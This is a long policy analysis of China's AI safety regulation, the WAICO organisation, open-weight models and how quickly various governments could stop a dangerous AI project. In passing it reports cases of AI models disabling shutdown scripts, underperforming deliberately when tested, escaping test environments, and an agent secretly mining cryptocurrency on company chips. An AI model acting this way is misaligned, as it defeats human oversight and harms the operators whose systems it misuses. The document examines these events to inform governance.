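Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content. The CAC issued the rules with the industry and police ministries and the broadcasting regulator. Providers must add a visible or audible notice to content that might mislead people, and a hidden label to the metadata of files. Companies don't need a regulator to approve their labels, but app stores must check whether an app generates content with AI and, if so, ask for evidence that the content is labeled. Regulators punish violations under existing laws. The rules help against fraud and fake news but do almost nothing to address the risks of superintelligence.

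The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees much of the work on technical standards. *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reported the ministry's count of these standards in August, along with plans for AI ethics reviews in several cities. Most Chinese standards are recommendations, which companies may ignore unless a regulator uses them to decide whether to approve a product. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) uses the security standard from the standards committee TC260 in this way. Companies may not sell products that fail to meet a mandatory standard.

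### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 deals with catastrophic risk most directly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has updated every September since 2024. Companies do not have to submit anything under the framework and face no penalty for ignoring it. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the yearly updates help the CAC keep its influence over AI policy.

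In the first version, TC260 said it could not rule out that a future AI would acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. The second version added that AI might make a sudden and unexpected leap in intelligence, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The second version also recommended "circuit breakers" that would let people stop a system. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, and a continued Party focus on information content.

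Some of these dangers had appeared in tests by the time TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to finish a task, deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, and broke out of test environments into real systems. The framework also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people may not be able to foresee or control how fast this happens or where it leads.

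The third version has much more practical advice. OhmyNews (2026), a Korean news site, compares the third version's rules for AI agents to personnel management. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves risky actions, and the company cancels an agent's credentials when retiring it. The third version also includes five grades of risk and regulatory "sandboxes" in which companies can try new products and, under certain conditions, avoid liability.

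But the same principles put innovation and development first. TC260 also classes foreign export controls that cut off chips and software as an inherent safety risk of AI. Losing chip supplies is a real problem for Chinese companies, but treating it as a safety problem lets officials count faster chip development as safety work, and could even make a slowdown look unsafe.

The framework can still affect companies, because TC260 can turn its advice into standards and ministries can turn standards into rules. This has already started for agents. In May 2026 the CAC, MIIT and the economic planning agency issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. It calls on developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and leaves final decisions to users. A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, says China has begun drafting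 a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters this would be the world's first such standard.

### What developers test and promise

Chinese developers have also made some commitments of their own. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and MiniMax signed later. Signatories promised to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a domestic pledge to set up safety teams and test their models for dangerous behaviour. Neither set of promises is legally binding.

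Outsiders have little evidence that the companies do all this. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded eight developers on safety, and Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba all scored in the D range. The best American grade was only a C+. The institute relies largely on published material, so it may underrate a company that reports mainly to its government, but a foreign government would also have difficulty seeing those reports.

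Some testing takes place outside the companies. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, tested leading Chinese and foreign models for risks such as cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. It found that none had crossed its "red lines", though some reasoning models had reached a lower warning level. Those models are now well behind the frontier. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, later reported on tests of coding models by a major state-affiliated think tank, which found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The think tank treated loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term.

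Chinese models have also misbehaved in ways that concern foreign testers. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Chinese researchers sometimes publish such incidents themselves. A team linked to Alibaba reported that an agent in training had opened a hidden connection to an outside server and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. The report was useful to other developers, but the team could have chosen not to publish it.

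China's nearest equivalent to the British institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under MIIT. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize.

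CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. It does not appear to test models itself, though some of its members do. Singer and colleagues found its leaders' claims of government support credible, but could not establish its exact relationship with the state. They thought the government probably backed it mostly to gain influence in international discussions. Even so, the association gives people who worry about catastrophic risk better access to officials, which could matter more in China than a public report.

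Its future is uncertain. Geopolitechs expected the new international body that became WAICO to take over much of its role abroad. In June 2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found that Beijing had still not clearly given any body the authority to evaluate frontier AI. At least seven civilian agencies and the armed forces have a stake in the subject, and the people who know most about testing models generally lack the authority to stop one.

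### New measures since July 2026

Chinese leaders have talked about loss of control much more openly since July. On 17 July, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this his first known warning specifically about loss of control over AI. She did not think it showed that Chinese leaders shared Western researchers' worries about alignment, since "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or reliance on domestic technology.

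Xi also called for new laws, risk-monitoring systems, and emergency response. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies could publish. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group noted that China still imposed only modest requirements on the underlying models. She thought officials had paid little attention to those models while they were far behind American ones, and had become more concerned as the gap closed.

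On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack outside systems. TC260 published the third version of its framework two weeks later.

The most important announcement came on 3 November, when Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law, as well as safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI systems. According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese report, developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. They would also get transition periods and sandboxes to make compliance easier.

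If "whole life cycle" includes training and internal use, the new standards could close the main gap in the Interim Measures. A duty to disclose incidents would also be valuable, especially if it covered failures in internal tests. But Wang did not say whether either would apply to a model that a company never released.

The timetable for an AI law is also uncertain. The government put one on its legislative agenda in 2023 and again in 2024, then dropped the reference to a specific law in 2025. That year, lawmakers instead added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article, which took effect in January 2026, supports AI research and calls for better monitoring of risks. In May 2026 the vice minister of justice, Wu Zeng, named comprehensive AI legislation as a priority for the year, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*.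 By November, officials were still promising to speed up the legislation.

### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* under the name Qing Yuan. The essay said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. It added that no single country could deal with such risks alone.

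*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the warning in *Qiushi* the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Officials and company managers read *Qiushi* to learn what the Party thinks. A warning there makes it safer for a Chinese scientist to raise the subject and harder for an official to dismiss it as an American fantasy.

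But the essay may reflect only the journal's view and not a change in policy. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also refer more loosely to a burst of progress. The warning takes up one sentence, after longer passages on deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, and autonomous weapons. The author does not call for a slowdown, and suggests that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate forecasts and disaster relief. The essay is some evidence that the Party recognises the danger, but weaker evidence that it would give up much to reduce it.

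### Growth, self-reliance and control

There is strong pressure to develop AI faster because the government wants it to raise productivity as the population ages and the property market struggles. In August 2025 the government set a target for adoption of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but it has no comparable target for testing frontier models.

American export controls add to this pressure, because Chinese leaders have seen that they cannot rely on foreign suppliers. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia called AI a "core sovereignty capability" and said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies. The state media outlet *Global Times* similarly described Amodei's call to slow down as part of a Cold War strategy against China, according to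 the broadcaster CNA.

China's armed forces also have an interest in faster progress. AI could help them find targets, guide drones and plan operations, and they would not want to face an American military with much better systems. China's deputy ambassador to the UN urged governments in September to be careful with military AI and avoid an arms race. That advice is sensible, but we can't tell from it what limits China's own forces observe.

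The Party also has a strong reason to fear losing control of AI, even if its leaders do not accept Western theories of alignment. It does not tolerate rival centres of power, whether religious groups, billionaires or generals, and an AI system that did not follow its orders would be a more dangerous rival than any of them.

This fear would encourage caution only if leaders expected a system to disobey. Reuters found that Chinese policymakers have generally regarded AI as powerful but governable. Some company leaders seem confident too. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. If officials believe these company leaders, the fear of being left behind is likely to influence policy more.

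### Could Beijing stop a dangerous project faster than a democracy?

People who think China could act faster can point to its treatment of other industries. In November 2020, regulators stopped what would have been the largest share sale in history, by the financial company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. In July 2021, the government banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects, destroying most of a very large industry. The same month, the Cyberspace Administration of China ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi's app, days after the company listed in New York.

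An AI company would have little chance of resisting such an order. It could not expect a court to suspend the order or opposition politicians to defend it. Many large companies have Party committees, and the state has small but influential stakes in parts of Alibaba and ByteDance. State-owned telecoms companies also run large data centres, so officials could cut off some of the computing power directly.

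However, the leadership would first have to learn that a project was dangerous. Without an empowered evaluator, a warning would probably have to travel from engineers to managers and then through several agencies, and many of the people passing it on would have reasons to play it down. Local officials might also play it down, because they compete for AI companies with subsidies and cheap computing power, and an accident could end their careers.

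The start of the Covid-19 pandemic shows how much harm this can do. On 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness. On 20 January, the government publicly confirmed that the illness was spreading between people, and three days later it locked down the city of 11 million. Once the leadership had decided, it acted faster than most democracies could, but the delay had already helped the virus spread. An AI system that could copy itself might spread in much less than three weeks.

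A free press and independent courts can slow a government down, but they also help it discover problems. The EU learned of some AI incidents from journalists. In China, a reporter who heard about an escape at a leading laboratory would need official permission to write about it, and an engineer who went to a foreign newspaper could go to prison. The NDRC has announced a duty to disclose incidents, which might partly make up for this, but only if companies expected to be punished more for hiding an accident than for having one.

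Supporters can reply that the government could learn of an accident without telling the public, because the security services watch important companies closely. That may well be true of a large accident, but the argument is weaker for a subtle one, such as a model deceiving its testers, because the people watching would also need to understand the tests.

Companies and local officials also sometimes disobey. Didi went ahead with its listing even though the CAC had reportedly urged it to wait. In 2021 the government ordered an end to bitcoin mining, which, like AI training, uses a lot of chips and electricity. Researchers at Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell to zero in July but was back above 20% by September, probably because many miners had hidden their machines instead of turning them off. A frontier training run would be harder to hide, since it needs thousands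 of scarce chips working closely together. Officials would have much more trouble stopping people from running a finished model on smaller groups of chips, particularly if its weights were already public.

Military projects are a more serious exception. The Interim Measures do not cover them, and the armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, rather than to the CAC. Xi could order a military laboratory to stop, but his decision would depend on reports from officers with a stake in the project's success. Civilian experts might never see the system. Democracies also have secret military programmes, but their parliaments and courts can sometimes force the military to disclose information.

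The decision to stop a project would rest with very few people. If Xi became convinced that a project threatened the Party or the country, he could probably stop it within days. If he chose to continue because he thought stopping would let the United States win, nobody in China could overrule him. The same power that helps China's government stop a project would also let him take control of a superintelligence that worked, which makes the government worse at preventing the concentration of power.

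China's advantage in speed may also be smaller than it looks. In June, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models within days of their launch, without a vote in Congress. A democracy can act that fast when the president already has the legal power and wants to use it. The controls restricted who could use the models, but they did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly ordered a company to halt a frontier training run.

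## Would other countries accept China as a leader in AI governance?

China's authority over AI developers ends at its border, so it can shape AI elsewhere only if other governments choose to follow it. It has sought their support mainly through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it founded with 28 other countries in Shanghai in July 2026. By November, 38 countries had signed the founding agreement, most of them in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The United States and the EU's members had not joined.

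### From a speech to an organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said that AI governance was fragmented and that countries needed a common framework, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). He warned of deepfakes, false statements that models present as fact, and the spread of the technology. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said the new body would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, as Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* reported. An opinion piece from the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) also described a platform for sharing technology and a "rapid response unit".

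Xi Jinping proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies at their summit in South Korea in November 2025, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The 29 founding countries signed the agreement to establish it on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi opened that year's World AI Conference. Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of July.

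China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, Beijing Daily reported. The foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify it and that there were now 38 founding members, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported.

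### What WAICO can do

A Council of members makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing for European standards bodies. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups. Any state may join.

The agreement includes a decision-making procedure, but Chinese officials have publicly said more about principles than about votes. They say members will act on sovereign equality and consultation, which suggests that Laos will formally have the same say as China. The official summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), gives no budget or formula for sharing costs. The budget matters because a host country that also pays most of the costs usually has more influence than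 its vote alone would give it.

WAICO's first priority is now to help developing countries use AI, through training, joint research and exchanges between officials. It will also match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the United Nations' work on AI. Ma's guidelines are no longer the first task, and the rapid response unit is not among the priorities that China announced in July. WAICO's functions still include harmonising technical standards and making AI systems work together, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states.

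None of these tasks gives WAICO power over frontier development. China has not announced that it will be able to inspect data centres, examine unreleased models, fine companies or stop training runs. Chinese state television reassured governments that joining would put no "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development, according to the business news service Yicai. Members could later decide that some constraints are necessary, but they have not joined on that understanding.

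Binding rules would also apply to few leading developers. China is the only member with companies near the frontier, and Beijing can already give them orders without an international organisation. WAICO could help more with companies that move their work abroad. Malaysia, for example, has many large data centres, some of which serve Chinese customers. If it and other members agreed to ask the same questions about large training runs, a Chinese developer would have less to gain from moving a run out of China.

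### Who joined and who stayed out

SESEC lists the 37 countries that had signed by early August: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). A Chinese government body estimated that they cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Based on UN figures, they have closer to 40% of the world's population, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

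No member of the G7 or the EU had joined WAICO, according to *Waico*, an opinion article in Singapore's The Business Times. India, South Korea, Israel, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are also not on the list of members. WAICO therefore has none of the countries that make the most advanced chips or the machines for producing them, and it has only one of the two countries that lead in frontier AI, China. India's World, a foreign affairs magazine, does not expect any Western country to join.

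China has won wider support for a new institution before. Its Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members, including Britain, Germany, France, Australia and South Korea, although the Obama administration had urged US allies to stay away. The bank lends money, publishes its accounts and gives members votes partly according to what they pay in, so finance ministries could see what they would get by joining. WAICO has so far offered rich countries much less, and they are now more suspicious of Chinese technology.

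China says it wants the United States to join WAICO. Xie Feng, its ambassador in Washington, repeated the invitation before November's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. The same report says observers see WAICO as a competitor to the American-led Pax Silica.

Chinese officials say that WAICO's members may work with anyone else, so joining doesn't require a country to choose sides. Magliveras (2026), an international lawyer at the University of the Aegean, compares the rivalry between the United States and China over AI to the Cold War. Many poor countries took help from both superpowers then, and WAICO's members could now take help from both China and the United States. Joining is therefore weak evidence that a government prefers Chinese rules.

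### China's case in its own terms

China presents itself first as a voice for countries left out of the AI boom. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi said at the launch of WAICO that it answered the call of the Global South, a loose term for developing countries. He warned against a "new historical injustice in AI" and said AI development should be a symphony, not a solo performance by one country. The grievance is real, since about a hundred states had joined none of the main AI initiatives by 2024.

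His promises were practical but small. Over five years China will offer developing countries 5,000 training places, set up cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and provide an AI weather-warning system to 30 countries, Caixin Global reported. If China divided the training places evenly among about 130 developing countries, each would get about eight a year.

The second part of the case is open technology. On 17 June 2026 the Chinese government published a white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*. At the press conference, Zhou Haibing, deputy head of China's economic planning agency, said China promoted open-source AI and rejected "closed and exclusive" development and technological monopolies (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). He meant mainly the American practice of keeping the best models closed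 and restricting chip exports. The argument appeals to governments that fear being cut off, though China also keeps some technologies to itself and restricts exports of rare earths.

China also promises to respect sovereignty, so that each country can choose its own AI systems and its own rules for them. That promise appeals to governments that dislike foreign lectures on human rights. Xi said that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations. He also warned against stretching national security too far, an obvious criticism of American export controls. But letting every state set its own rules is poorly suited to superintelligence, because a failure in one country could harm all the others.

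The fourth part is human control, which Xi also called for in July. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) interprets him as opposing models that train themselves and become a superintelligence beyond human control. In practice, it adds, Communist Party bodies would have that control, and other governments can agree with Xi about the danger but still not want those bodies in charge.

### How open-weight models win influence

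A government that wants to lead on AI rules is more persuasive if its companies make AI that people want. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released just before the Shanghai conference, ranked third in the world at the time and was much cheaper to run than the leading American models. Chatham House argues that China's diplomacy would get little attention without models like it.

Alibaba's Qwen models have had nearly a billion downloads, according to South China Morning Post figures that Chatham House cites. The number of users is lower, because one developer may download many versions and automated systems download the same files repeatedly. Still, the total is a sign that Chinese models have become a normal choice for programmers in many countries.

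American companies use Chinese open-weight models too. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that start-ups and large companies were adopting them because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. According to the news site The Record, their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had already said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Qwen for customer service. The chairs called the trend a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work. If companies in the country most hostile to Chinese technology choose these models for their price, companies in Kenya or Brazil have even more reason to do so.

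But a company can use Qwen without accepting anything China says about governance. Once it has the weights on its own servers, it needs no permission from Alibaba or Beijing. Customers like open weights because no government can cut off access to them the way Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June. For the same reason, China gets less leverage from its models than the United States gets from closed ones.

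In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments published by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, its researcher Veronika Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread more through models and infrastructure than through documents. A ministry that builds its services on Qwen may find it easiest to adopt Chinese testing methods and technical standards too, and its engineers may have taken Chinese training courses. This resembles the Brussels effect, except that companies would follow Chinese standards to use a product rather than to sell one.

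Poor countries also need hardware to run a large model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about ten Nvidia H200 chips. A university in Zambia might therefore have the legal right to use the model but still have to rent it from a foreign cloud company. Smaller open models are more useful to such users and also less dangerous.

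### A released model cannot be recalled

Letting people download its AI models wins China partners but also weakens its control, because Beijing could not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

Users can also remove a model's safeguards. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and other subjects that Beijing censors. That made R1 more useful outside China, but similar retraining could remove a model's refusal to help with an attack.

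Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China wrote for DigiChina that Chinese companies may stop publishing their best models, because releasing them becomes riskier as they become more powerful and because frontier training is so expensive that developers will need the income from closed models. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis who contributed to the CEIAS collection, argues that Chinese companies may lack the money to keep competing, because a developer cannot charge much for a model that anyone can run.

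The Chinese government seems to be considering limits on foreign access to Chinese models. Chatham House, citing the Financial Times, notes that agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' model weights. Rebecca Arcesati, another of DigiChina's contributors, said it was unclear whether officials were worried about safety or about foreigners learning from Chinese technology. Schaefer thought Xi's speech showed that China was not yet ready to give up open source.

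Restrictions would make governance easier but would hurt China's diplomacy. A country that joined WAICO for open technology would see Beijing deciding who could use the best models, much as Washington had done. China could reduce the damage by publishing smaller models and giving partners access to the largest ones over the internet, where the developer can monitor their use and withdraw access. It could also let outside experts test each large model before releasing the weights. A delay of two or three months for testing would do partners little harm, and WAICO could set the rules for it.

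### Reasons for distrust

Many governments fear that Chinese AI companies would pass information to the state. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the work of the intelligence services. In early 2025 Italy blocked DeepSeek's app over privacy, and Australia and Taiwan barred it from government devices. Running DeepSeek's models on local servers keeps user data from going to China, but users might still worry about hidden flaws in the models and political censorship in their answers.

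Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, writing for CEIAS, argues that WAICO will make state control of information look normal. He thinks China doesn't need WAICO to replace other institutions, because members can promote the same ideas elsewhere. He is particularly worried about Serbia, a candidate for EU membership. Caster is objecting more about human rights than catastrophic risk, but the two are connected, because a government that used advanced AI to silence critics would also silence people who warned that the AI was unsafe.

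In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. The medians were 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Few of WAICO's future members were surveyed, so the results mostly reflect opinion in countries that did not join.

Secrecy is a more direct problem for safety. An Associated Press investigation found that in January 2020 Chinese officials withheld the coronavirus's genome for more than a week after government laboratories had decoded it. Foreign scientists lost time they could have used to develop tests. Other governments may therefore doubt that China would tell them promptly about a dangerous AI model, and WAICO has not announced any duty to report incidents.

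Chinese companies are more open than American ones about their released models. Anyone with enough chips can study Kimi K3 without Moonshot's permission, whereas outsiders need Anthropic's consent to examine the inside of a Claude model. But the public cannot study models that Chinese companies keep in-house. Blablová notes that researchers have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into harmful answers than Western ones. She thinks WAICO could make AI safer worldwide if it promoted stricter testing of Chinese models.

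### Development first

Others object that China offers help with developing AI when the world needs limits on it. Blablová says WAICO mostly groups together projects that China already runs with individual countries. Members' requests and proposals support her view. Cambodia's prime minister asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional office and proposed a "digital bridge" with China.

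At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iran asked for affordable access to chips and models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran also proposed a department for AI ethics and warned about military use of AI. The department and the warning are relevant to safety, but neither would limit how capable a developer could make its next model.

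A poor country has good reason to put access to AI first. It cannot slow down a laboratory in California or Hangzhou, but AI could help it now with farming and medicine. Access could also bring governments into discussions they have so far followed from outside. Officials from 38 countries might then learn through WAICO how to test a model or handle an incident. That would be useful even if the organisation never limited anyone, but it would not stop a race between the leading developers.

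China's chip shortage makes its offer of access harder to deliver, because its own companies need most of the advanced chips they can get. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says that China is short of chips for safety evaluation as well as for training and running models. A government that wants a large data centre soon will therefore probably still have to buy American chips, on terms that Washington sets. In the meantime, China can offer models, engineers and cheap electrical equipment.

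### Does WAICO compete with the United Nations?

Chinese officials say the UN should be the main channel for AI governance, and one of WAICO's stated purposes is to support it. But WAICO is outside the UN system, and it began work just as the UN was starting its own Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel on AI. Small foreign ministries have few AI specialists, so attending WAICO meetings in Shanghai makes it harder for them to prepare for UN meetings in Geneva or New York.

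António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, did not treat WAICO as a rival. He attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. He also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. In the same speech, he praised China's open-source models and asked for mutually recognised standards on model testing, risk and liability. WAICO could usefully draft the testing standards if it invited experts from countries that have not joined.

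Caster and Blablová expect WAICO to give China more influence inside the UN. WAICO's 38 members make up about a fifth of the General Assembly, and Blablová thinks China is building a standing group of supporters there. Caster says China prefers UN processes in which only governments negotiate to those that also include companies, engineers and campaigners. Government-only negotiations could be bad for AI safety, because the people who find dangerous behaviour in models usually work for companies or independent laboratories.

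### Is the United States any more trusted?

Countries that dislike China could still follow its lead if the United States looks worse. Blablová points out that American policy on foreign access to Anthropic's models changed quickly and confusingly in 2026, which could make China seem a more predictable partner. A government that needs a model to still work next year may be safer with an open-weight one from a country it distrusts than with a closed one from a friendly country that might withdraw it.

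American surveillance has also caused distrust. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the United States collected huge amounts of foreigners' data, partly through American technology companies. Later that year Germany accused the United States of monitoring Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. The United States has abandoned agreements too, including the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which it left in 2018 although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying.

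The comparison is fair, but it weakens the case for American leadership more than it strengthens the case for China's. People who distrust the US government can still learn a good deal about it from American courts, journalists and former officials. Newspapers published Snowden's documents, and Congress changed part of the surveillance law two years later. A foreign government that suspected China of hiding an AI accident would have fewer ways to find out.

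### Three earlier promises

China's record in other agreements is a better test than its statements about AI. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, developing countries had to stop producing the chemical CFC-11 by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that world emissions had been rising again for several years. Measurements in South Korea and Japan showed that a large part of the increase came from eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces, and undercover investigators found Chinese foam factories using the chemical. The government raided factories and tightened its monitoring. By 2019 emissions from the region had fallen back to their earlier level.

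China's government had failed to enforce the Montreal Protocol on its own companies, but it corrected the problem after foreign scientists found it. Compliance was also fairly cheap, because substitutes for CFC-11 existed and the illegal producers were small.

In September 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, or knowingly support such hacking. The American security company FireEye saw far fewer break-ins by Chinese groups in the following months, though it said the decline began in 2014. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise, and the Justice Department charged two Chinese men over a long hacking campaign. China denied the accusations. The agreement had no inspectors, so each government had to judge the other's compliance from evidence that its own intelligence services were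 reluctant to publish.

China ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996, but refused outright to comply when a tribunal set up under the convention ruled against it in July 2016. The tribunal found that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. China had refused to take part in the case, which the Philippines had brought, and it called the ruling null and void. Its coastguard has since used water cannon against Philippine boats. Other great powers have also rejected rulings, as the United States did with the World Court's 1986 judgment for Nicaragua, but that would do little to reassure a small country.

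Chinese leaders would see superintelligence as a matter of national security, which makes it more like the South China Sea than like foam factories. Other governments would therefore be unwise to accept a Chinese promise about secret research without a way to check it. A promise to test models before publishing their weights would be much easier to trust, since outsiders could repeat the tests on the published models and compare the results.

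## What could each do if a developer were close to superintelligence?

Three hypothetical cases help compare what the EU, NATO and China could do about a project close to superintelligence. In the first, an American company uses an unreleased model to do most of its AI research. In the second, a Chinese company is days away from publishing the weights of a model that can hack power grids and hospitals. In the third, a government secretly trains a very capable model for its armed forces.

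The first case is close to what companies already plan. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes OpenAI's goals of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

The times in the table are rough estimates from how quickly each actor has moved before.

| Case | EU | NATO | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American company automates its research | Would hear from the company, a whistleblower or the press. The Commission could demand documents within weeks and restrict European sales within months. Washington might impose tariffs or forbid the company to share the model. | Would hear what Washington chose to share. All 32 members would have to agree, so Washington could block any decision. NATO could compel nothing. | Would depend on spies and hackers. Xi could decide within days, but only to negotiate, speed up Chinese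 work or try sabotage. Washington might treat sabotage as an attack. |
| A Chinese company is about to publish dangerous weights | Would probably hear when the company announced the model. The Commission could ban its sale in the EU, probably too late, but could not stop publication. Beijing might forbid the company to cooperate. | Would hear from members' testers and spies. Members could secure their own networks within days, but NATO could not stop publication. Beijing could ignore its protests. | Would hear from the company, if officials asked. Ministries or Party leaders could forbid publication within days. China is the home state, so no foreign government could overrule them. |
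| A government runs a secret military project | Would depend on member states' intelligence. Sanctions would need all 27 governments and could take months. The AI Office could not inspect the project, even inside the EU. A foreign power might retaliate. | Would depend on members' intelligence. All 32 would have to agree on a response, in days or months. They could threaten a foreign government, which might speed up. Washington could block action against its own project. | Would know about its own project, which Xi could stop within days. Abroad it would depend on its spies, and could negotiate, threaten or try sabotage. The other government might fight back. |

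### An American company automates its own research

Companies often use a model internally for months before they sell it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and Pistillo considers it unclear whether the AI Act covers internal use. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier says the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase if a developer suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). The summer's break-ins might meet that condition. So might an incident that Google disclosed in September, in which a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). A company that automated its research without an accident would not meet the condition, even though it might be much closer to superintelligence.

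The Commission would also be slow. Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026 and offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in late May, but the Commission could not confirm that ENISA was testing the model until September, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA did not get the newer version, Mythos 5.1. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that companies may change their internal systems faster than their products, because internal systems have no release dates. After waiting several months, officials might be examining a model that the company had already replaced.

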